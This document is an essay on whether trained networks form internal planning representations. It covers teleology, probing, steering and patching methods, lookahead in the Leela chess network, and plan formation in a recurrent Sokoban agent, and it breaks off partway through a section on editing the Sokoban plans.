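# Internal planning representations and anticipatory teleology in trained networks

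## The puzzle of a future goal and how planning is looked for in networks

A planning representation is an internal state of a trained neural network that stands for something the network has yet to produce and helps cause both that outcome and the steps toward it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a much-discussed example. Researchers at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They report that a state standing for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, and that this state influenced the word "like" as well as the last word.

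The natural description of this is that the model chose the words before "rabbit" for the sake of "rabbit", but explaining what that means is harder.

### A goal that does not exist yet

A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), explains something by its purpose, an outcome that comes later. Causes, however, come before their effects. The philosopher Garson illustrates the difficulty with the kidney, which must be in the body before it can filter blood. How can the filtering explain why the kidney is there, unless the future influences the present? The couplet raises the same question, because when the model writes "like", the text does not yet contain a "rabbit" that could have any effect.

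The outcome may also never occur. If someone stops the program after "starving", it never writes "rabbit", yet whatever explained "starving" still explains it. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, considers this a worse problem than future causes, because it seems to make causes of things that never exist. Tugby, in *Teleology*, finds it reassuring. A knife can have the function of cutting and never cut anything, and in that case no future cutting affects the knife. Tugby infers that statements about function are at least partly about what a thing is like now. This is a useful hint for studying networks, because experimenters can inspect and change a network's present state.

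Aristotle gave the classical account of explanation by purpose. One of his four kinds of cause is the final cause, "that for the sake of which a thing is done", as health is the purpose of walking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, such explanations do not depend on beliefs, desires or intentions, so one can ask what a network's states are for without first deciding whether it has a mind.

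Two answers to the puzzle are tested here. The first is that a represented outcome accounts for purpose in natural terms. The representation exists now and acts like any other cause, and because it stands for the later outcome, the behaviour it produces is for the sake of that outcome. The second is that the same causal story is right, but the word "purpose" adds nothing to it. Tugby attributes to the philosopher Ernest Nagel the related view that scientists may freely use teleological language but could in principle replace it with talk of mechanisms.

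The dispute is a conceptual one about what makes a state represent an outcome, and whether a network acts for the sake of an outcome when a state that represents it also helps cause it. Capraru warns that purposes in minds need a natural explanation too, which bears on the first answer. If we can define a representation only by assuming a purpose, then pointing to a representation leaves purpose unexplained. Both answers also assume that the network contains such a state, which is an empirical question.

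### Layers, passes and states

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using fixed weights, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results on. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's outputs on some measure. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

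Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for every token position at every layer. We write *h*(*l*, *i*) for the activations after layer *l* at position *i*. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process information within each position. Attention moves information between positions, and in these models it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. At the final position, the network produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

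The model writes "His" in one forward pass and "hunger" in another, but producing one token at a time does not rule out planning further ahead. The activations at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, and attention can draw on them in every later pass. A state that forms at the line break can therefore affect each word of the second line.

Recurrent networks keep information in another way. At each step *t* such a network combines its previous hidden state with the new input:

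*h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the input at that step and *f* is the function learned in training. Information from earlier steps can affect later ones only through *h*, unless it also appears in the new input. A plan in such a network would be a part of the hidden state that persists over several steps, perhaps changing as new inputs arrive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that in 1991 Elman traced the path of a simple recurrent network's hidden states as it processed the successive words of a sentence.

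### From behaviour to intervention

Behaviour is the weakest evidence of planning, because different mechanisms can produce the same text. The model could have written the rabbit couplet, which rhymes and makes sense, in at least two ways. It could have improvised, writing a plausible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen the rhyme early and written toward it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected improvisation and changed their minds only after examining the activations.

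Probing goes inside the network. The experimenter runs the model on many couplets, saves the activations at the line break, and labels each set with the word that later ended the second line. A small classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the label from the activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use a common linear form,

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

in which a weighted sum of the activations gives each candidate word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe does better than chance on couplets it has not seen, the activations contain information about the coming word. This much is fairly easy to establish. Whether the network uses the information is another matter, and one that early probing work largely took for granted, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out.

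A probe can predict a network's future output from a unit that has no effect on that output, as an invented network that counts in twos shows. The network takes a number *n* as input and has two internal units, *a* = *n* + 2 and *b* = *n* + 8. Its output is 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*, and each output becomes the next input. Starting from 4, the network produces 6, 8, 10, 12. At the first step *b* is already 12, and a probe on *b* would predict the fourth number perfectly from any starting point. But *b* has a weight of zero in the output, so the network would still produce 6, 8, 10, 12 if *b* were set to 100.

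Real networks show the same gap between what probes can recover and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a state does nothing. Ma and Rui found that information can be decodable but have little effect in rhyming too. In several large models with publicly available weights, a probe could recover the coming rhyme at the line break, but interventions there had almost no effect on the rhyme the model wrote.

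Steering is an intervention in which the experimenter adds a direction *v* to the activations while the network runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compute the direction from mean activations. For example, they take the mean at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the mean for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at a single token. Experimenters can also steer by boosting or suppressing a feature, a component of the activations that responds to one recognisable concept.

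Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a planning representation was present at the chosen position. This inference seems too quick, because a strong enough intervention might trigger a process that is normally idle. The experiment would then show that the network can respond to a planning state, but not that the states it produces itself play that role. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) addresses the problem by testing steering with changes the size of those that occur naturally between inputs. Suppressing an already active feature also helps, since it removes something the network itself produced. The concern will not apply in every case, since steering agreed with activation patching in the three largest models that Ma and Rui compared.

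Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions shows where this information affects the output. For couplets, the two prompts are first lines with different rhymes, and the experimenter measures how often the patched run's second line rhymes with the other prompt.

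Patching has an advantage over steering in that the inserted values are ones the network computed for itself. Everything the two prompts share, such as language and grammar, also stays much the same, so the experiment isolates the difference between them. This makes it the strongest of the usual kinds of evidence, with several cautions:

- The direction of the patch matters. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the original ones were necessary. If two parts of a network each suffice for a rhyme, corrupting either one alone may change nothing, and the experimenter could wrongly dismiss both.
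- A result holds for the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda caution against extending it to the model's behaviour in general.
- Patching only part of an activation can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch can combine a direction that carries the information but has no effect with a direction that is normally dormant but can affect the output. The patch works, yet the network never used that combination.

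Showing that a network plans takes more than a sound experiment in which changing a unit changes a later output. In the network that counts in twos, setting *a*, the unit it does use, to 20 at the first step makes the network produce 20, 22, 24, 26. This changes the fourth number, so *a* is a cause of it, but nothing in the network has planned that number, because each number simply follows from the one before.

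### Lookahead, search and planning

Lookahead and search require different evidence. Lookahead means using information about later moves or states to choose the current move. A chess network looks ahead if information about the position two moves from now helps determine the move it selects. Search is more demanding because the network must generate several possible continuations, evaluate them and choose among them. A network can look ahead without searching. For example, it might have learned from many games that a certain arrangement of pieces leads to a particular checkmate, and its activations might mark the mating square even though it never compares that line of play with another. Evidence of search would have to include the rejected alternatives and their evaluation. Finding two candidate outcomes represented side by side suggests search, but does not show that the network worked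 out what would follow from each.

Planning here requires an internal representation that meets two conditions, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set for language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a token or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to produce a context that suits the later token. Decoding the token from the activations satisfies neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could likely predict its future tokens, although the task needs no planning.

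Their other example meets one of the two conditions but probably not the other. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If a representation of "Austin" is already active at "Texas", and removing it prevents the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. It is also backward planning only if the representation helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would be the obvious next word whatever the capital was called.

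Definitions differ somewhat on how the conditions fit together. Maar and colleagues treat forward and backward planning as two stages of a single mechanism, one that creates the representation and one that uses it for the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) formally defines planning by a feature that encodes a future token and influences whether that token appears, and assumes that planning also affects intermediate tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is safer, because the Texas case suggests that planning can occur without those effects. All of these definitions concern implicit planning, which happens in the activations. A model that writes out a list of steps and then carries them out is planning explicitly, in text that anyone can read.

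Backward planning brings back the puzzle about purpose. If the "rabbit" state caused only the word "rabbit", there would be no reason to say that the network produced "like" in order to reach "rabbit". To support that claim, a state must represent the later word and help cause the earlier one. Experimenters must also find where that state acts. The planning site is the position in the text where a planning representation forms and where intervening on it changes the output. A network could have a state that represents the later word and helps cause the earlier one without doing any search, if it represented only one ending and adjusted its earlier words to reach it.

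## A chess network that represents its later moves

Planning representations are easier to look for in chess than in poetry because many chess positions have only one winning line of play, which a program can work out. An experimenter therefore knows in advance which later move to look for inside a network. Most of this work concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

Leela is a chess engine made of a neural network and a search program. The network takes in a position and produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program explores sequences of moves and replies. It returns most often to moves that have a high probability or lead to positions with a good value, and the engine plays the move the program visited most.

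These searches also provide the training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the engine plays games against itself and uses the visit counts as the target for the policy. If the search spent 80% of its visits on a knight move, training moves the network's probability for that move toward 80%. The result of the game is the target for the value. Training therefore pushes the network to produce in one forward pass an answer that a search reached by trying many continuations.

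*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network of the chess engine Leela with the engine's search program switched off. The network still plays well without search. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The full engine looks ahead using its search program, whose code anyone can read. Without that program, the network evaluates a position in a single forward pass, so any lookahead has to take place in its activations. The network may not look ahead at all. It could instead have learned many rules of thumb, for example that a knight move attacking two pieces at once is usually good.

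### Squares as tokens

Leela's network is a transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and information can pass between any two squares in either direction. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that move information between squares in parallel. Each head has its own table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from each of the 64.

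At the end of the pass, the network scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve. They could test this by checking whether the activations on a square where a piece will land later affect the move the network picks now. *Chessformer* (2026) gives some independent support for reading squares in this way. It found features in a related chess network that respond to forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and to pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. These features were most active on the squares involved.

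The researchers count each turn by either player as a move. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line, and kept those that met three conditions:

- A much weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of 10% or less, so the moves were hard to find by simple rules.
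- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious and there was one definite third move to look for.

The filter left about 22,500 puzzles and favoured a certain kind of position. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ, so the results apply mainly to sharp positions with a forced line and provide little evidence about ordinary play.

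### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the main example, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. On a simple count of pieces, the first move loses a knight for nothing. The rook move two turns later makes it good, and the rook is still on d4 when Leela picks the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested the importance of h4 with activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated many slightly altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose an alteration that spoiled the winning move for Leela but hardly changed the weak network's output, reasoning that simple rules would miss such a difference but lookahead would not. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered board,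 to see whether the original activations were necessary.

The altered board in the example differed from the original only on h6, so it is unsurprising that h6 was the important square in the early layers. In the late layers g6 mattered most, which is also unsurprising because the network reads the knight move's score partly from there. In the middle layers the important square was h4, and neither explanation applies to it.

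The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Patching the target square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

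Information on h4 can influence the knight move only if something carries it to g6. When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that brings information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so this is a very precise result, although it concerns a minority of puzzles. It does not hold where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other weights has the larger effect.

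Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time". The phrase is figurative, and no future event affects the computation. The head moves information from h4 to g6, two squares on the same board, within a single layer of one forward pass.

The network also seems to compute what would follow from the later move. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention resembles the way a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook will land on h4, a rook head could identify the squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers used puzzles with lines longer than three moves and blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking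 a random square, had little effect.

These interventions show that the square matters but not what its activations stand for. For that Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12, which scores each square *y* by comparing its activations with those at the first move's target square *t*:

*p*(*y*) = softmax(*Uh*(*l*, *y*) · *Vh*(*l*, *t*) + *c*)

*U* and *V* are learned matrices, *c* is a learned bias, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the third move lands on *y*. After layer 12, the probe identified the right square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy must come from what Leela learned in training. The test used only puzzles that Leela solved and that had a forced line, so accuracy would probably be lower in positions with several reasonable continuations.

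Together, the experiments give good evidence that Leela has a state that represents a later move and helps cause an earlier one. This resembles backward planning in language models, but forward planning works differently here. On White's next turn, Leela receives the new position as a fresh input and computes its move from scratch, whereas a network with memory, such as the Sokoban agent discussed later, can keep a plan and revise it. The state on h4 no longer exists when the rook moves. It helped cause the rook move only through its effect on the board, because the knight sacrifice led to a position in which that move wins.

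### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted puzzles by numbering their target squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

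The sorting showed that the importance of L12H12 depends on the position. It was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but in 123 puzzles no single head had much effect. L12H12 also played a larger part in lines that end in checkmate. In some longer lines without checkmate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, seemed to do similar work. Leela therefore does not appear to have one general lookahead mechanism. If it does, L12H12 is only the part that handles certain sacrifices and captures.

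The mechanism does generalise somewhat to later moves, though. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent twice replies on the square where the player's piece has just landed, and almost none in 11233 puzzles. Cruz proposes that L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or moves three to five. Separately memorised combinations are a weaker explanation for a mechanism reused at different depths than for one tied to the third move.

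The evidence for the seventh move is weak. A probe for the move's target square did better on Leela than on a random network, but the probe's accuracy was low, and Cruz considers the seventh move close to the limit. Cruz's summary that Leela can process information "up to seven moves ahead" is best read as an upper bound.

Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good lines, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of roughly one half. Patching the *third* move's square in one line often made the *first* move of the other line more likely. This is what we would expect if each candidate draws support from information about its own continuation, because weakening one candidate's support leaves the other ahead. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner described a similar, earlier test, which was unpublished, on puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate.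 Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the researchers disrupted only one of the two, but fell sharply when they disrupted both. This makes sense if either route is enough to win, but the evidence comes from only a few puzzles.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs of separate processing in BT4, a newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features on average, an overlap of 7.05% when measured as shared features divided by all the features in either set. The overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move. So the network computes its support for different candidate moves largely in parallel. This does not establish that it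 looks ahead in parallel, because many of these features may describe only the current board.

### How the chosen move forms across the layers

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They took the activations after each layer, skipped the contributions of the remaining layers, and read off the move the network would have made. The network did not settle on a move early and then show steadily rising confidence in it.

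In one puzzle the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate on the player's next turn. The policy decoded from the input favoured queen moves. In the early layers it favoured captures, and by layer 9 it favoured checks. At layer 12 the top choice was a quiet rook move. The sacrifice ranked first only in the final output, and all the earlier choices shown would have lost.

Playing strength also rose unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the policy read from the input had an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 351. The rating was 993 after layer 5 and only 1,082 after layer 10, then rose to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. The late rise begins at about the depth where Jenner and colleagues saw the important information pass from the third move's square to the first move's. Lookahead may cause the rise, but no one has shown that it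 does. Lin and colleagues also found that in BT4 the influential features become concentrated on the chosen move's two squares in later layers. We would expect this whatever the method, since the network scores a move from those squares.

In what Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Lookahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, L12H12 again carried information from it, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Yet the network still chose a different move, in most cases a quiet move instead of the correct check or capture.

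They suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which works well in most games but badly in puzzles that call for a sacrifice. To test this, they steered the network at layer 13 to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than steering in random directions did. I hesitate to conclude that the steering simply uncovered solutions the network had already found, because the change was large, about half the typical size of the activations, and on a broader set of puzzles it also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved. Some of the gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive in general.

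Even so, the forgotten puzzles show that Leela can represent a later move, and that this can raise the probability of the first move, without determining which move it plays. To say that Leela played a move for the sake of a later one, we need to find the later move in its activations and also know that Leela would have played something else in that position without it.

### Search or learned patterns

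In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the LessWrong forum user p.b. disputes the idea that Leela calculates, arguing that the network may only have learned patterns that extend over several moves, much as an experienced player recognises a familiar sacrifice and checkmate at a glance.

The post tests this on composed chess problems, which differ from the positions in ordinary games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained, and Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. It did better on longer checkmates. Its estimated probability of winning was about 40% when it found the right move and about 30% when it did not, regardless of the length of the checkmate. p.b. reasons that if Leela found the moves by calculating, longer checkmates should be harder, and its estimate should be high when it finds the solution.

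The result about length is weak evidence because, as the post notes, composers of short problems tend to choose more surprising first moves. The win estimates are stronger evidence, since a network that had found a forced checkmate should not estimate its chance of winning at 40%. But these problems are very hard, and Leela may have chosen many of the right first moves because they looked natural, without representing what came next. That would explain the low estimates and leave open whether it represents later moves in other positions. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude lucky first moves by discarding puzzles that the weak network found easy. In their puzzles, patching the third move's square lowered the win estimate much as it lowered the probability of the best move, so the estimate did depend on the later move. The post grants that its results would fit a network that relies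 mostly on patterns and occasionally on lookahead.

The discussion thread *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* raises a deeper objection. It argues that patching and probing cannot distinguish pattern recognition from lookahead, even in principle, because any network that reliably finds these moves must contain the relevant information. The two differ in how the network got that information, which cannot be determined by finding the information in the network.

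I think this objection is right about search but mistaken about lookahead, at least as defined here. If a learned pattern includes the rook's arrival on h4, and a state representing that arrival affects the choice of the knight move, the network is looking ahead, regardless of how it acquired that state. Contrary to the objection, a network could also succeed without such a state, by having learned that a knight on g6 is good in this kind of position and storing nothing about h4. The experiments give us reason to reject that possibility for many of the puzzles.

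Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela searches, which would be a stronger claim than look-ahead. They list among their limitations that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. An early version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* called the results an "existence proof" of complex algorithmic mechanisms, but the conference version softened this to "evidence".

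In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the researchers had hoped to find a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. He could not tell whether the network starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares for it, or takes each possible first move and evaluates it by its best continuation. This distinction bears on whether the later move is a goal or a forecast, which a later section discusses. Some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. He would not have trusted the probe alone. Subtracting the direction it had found hurt the network's performance, but random changes did similar damage. He guessed that the network always does some lookahead, but that it often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the answer.

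One way to test for search is to look for mistakes that a search would prevent, and Leela makes them. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, its own value estimate is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so trying both moves and comparing the results would have been enough. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which a queen capture on h7 is immediate checkmate, yet BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The checkmate's probability depended on features for White's bishop controlling h7 and for the range of Black's rook. When the researchers altered the activations as though the rook defended h7, the probability fell to 9.3%. This looks like a weighing of facts about attack and defence, whereas a search one move deep would have found the checkmate. Such occasional errors are evidence against a general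 search procedure that the network runs reliably, but they don't rule out search in other positions.

Unfamiliar positions offer another test, since search should carry over to them better than learned patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, and found that it made good moves in puzzles unlike its training data. It did worse than programs with explicit search at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another network of the same size has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. Both Chess960 results suggest heavy reliance on familiar patterns, though neither study establishes how much of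 the loss comes from poorer lookahead and how much from poorer judgement of strange positions.

Cruz's two-line puzzles are the best evidence that Leela searches, because they show the network using information about the continuations of two candidate moves at once. This comes close to meeting the definition of search, but Leela gave both first moves about the same probability, so there was no clearly rejected line to examine. Cruz concludes that he cannot say whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The data support lookahead in forced tactical positions and, less firmly, the representation of two lines together, but they do not yet show that Leela chooses moves by generating continuations and comparing them.

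Two other experiments would be more informative. One is to train a network on games that contain no instance of a particular checkmating pattern and see whether it still finds that checkmate. Another is to try to replace the later move that the network represents with a different one and see whether the first move changes to suit it. Jenner told Filan that he had no result of the second kind.

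## A Sokoban agent that forms and revises plans

Unlike Leela, a network with memory can keep a plan from one move to the next. The best-studied network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square.

The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. To push a box in a different direction, the player must first walk to another side of it. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

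### An agent without a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a network through rewards. In one common setup for Sokoban, the agent (the network together with the moves it makes) earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. A model-based agent has a model of the game that predicts what each move would do, and a planning program that uses the model to compare moves. A model-free agent has neither. Its network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move, along with a value, which estimates the reward still to come. After each move, training adjusts the weights in the direction

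(*g* − *v*) ∇log *π*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the move it made, *v* is its value estimate and *g* is the reward that followed. If the move turned out better than the estimate, it becomes more likely in similar positions. The rule contains no reference to plans. "Model-free" describes only what the designers supplied, however, and the network may still learn something that works like a model.

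Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether such a network could learn to plan. They designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, each of three layers stores a list of 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one entry in that list across all squares, like a map of the board. Each layer updates its channels by applying the same kernels everywhere on the board. Kernels are small tables of weights that combine the numbers on a square with those on the eight squares around it.

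The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. If *f* stands for one tick, *h* for the memory and *x*(*t*) for the board, the recurrent update given earlier becomes

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*f*(*f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)), *x*(*t*)), *x*(*t*))

Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent does, and tested whether theirs could cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. The DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, the gap between its performance on those levels and on new ones was 6.5%, compared with 33.5% for a smaller version. They also made trained agents stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, which gave the network extra ticks on an unchanged board. This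 raised performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

The third result is the most suggestive, because a network with only fixed reactions to the board would gain little from processing the same board again. But it doesn't show what the network does with the extra time, since a complicated set of rules of thumb might also need several ticks to reach a stable output.

### Reading a route from the network's memory

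Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, so for each square they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode had ended.

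The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a square, so it had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five classes. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures how well a probe finds the squares in each class without false alarms and counts all five classes equally.

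For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. Probes on the network's memory predicted both pieces of information far better in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the memory probes. The network had evidently already computed most of this information and stored the result for each square at that square's position in its memory.

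In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on the hardest levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and their probe for the agent's own directions scored 72.3%. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is a much longer range than the three to seven moves in the chess experiments, although a box's route through a maze is more predictable than a chess game.

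Bush and colleagues drew the probe's output as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Mistakes were more common in the agent's walking path than in the box routes, and most disappeared within a few steps. The researchers suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then the walking path.

### How routes grow and change

The arrows appear over successive ticks. In some levels, a route extends from a box toward a target. In others, it extends backward from the target until it reaches a box. Several routes can grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

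Routes also change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor to a target. That route would fail because the agent could not get past the box in the corridor to push it around the corner. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that works. In other levels, two boxes initially have routes to the same target, and one box's route then switches to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a route partway through an episode, the network produced a route around it.

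These are selected examples from levels the researchers built to make plans easy to see. The pictures alone cannot show whether a route disappeared because the network judged and rejected it.

A more systematic test used levels with a dead-end corridor. One box and one target are at the far end. A second target is at the entrance, and the agent and a second box start beside it. The agent can fill the entrance target immediately, but this seals the corridor and loses the level, so it must first push the second box out of the way. Without extra time, the agent solved at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long. To do the same with longer corridors, it needed two extra steps for a length of 10 and three for a length of 14.

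We would expect this if the network extends a path backward from the far end and detects the problem only when the path reaches the entrance. The probes show this process in five levels with the longest corridor. During the extra steps, the agent's represented path grew back toward the entrance, and its planned first move then changed from the fatal push to a safe one. The agent failed all five levels without extra time and solved them when given five extra steps.

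Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate plan representations gained more from extra computation time. This is weaker evidence than the corridor results, since many abilities improve together during training.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent gains extra computing time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score of about 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matched moments outside cycles, so the agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points per step otherwise.

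Some cycles are probably accidents, and we can't tell which from the averages. But when Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the circling matters mostly because of the time it takes up, not because of where the agent walks.

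### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues changed the represented routes to test whether they affect behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally took the short one. In one set of levels the agent chose between paths for itself, and in the other between routes for a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

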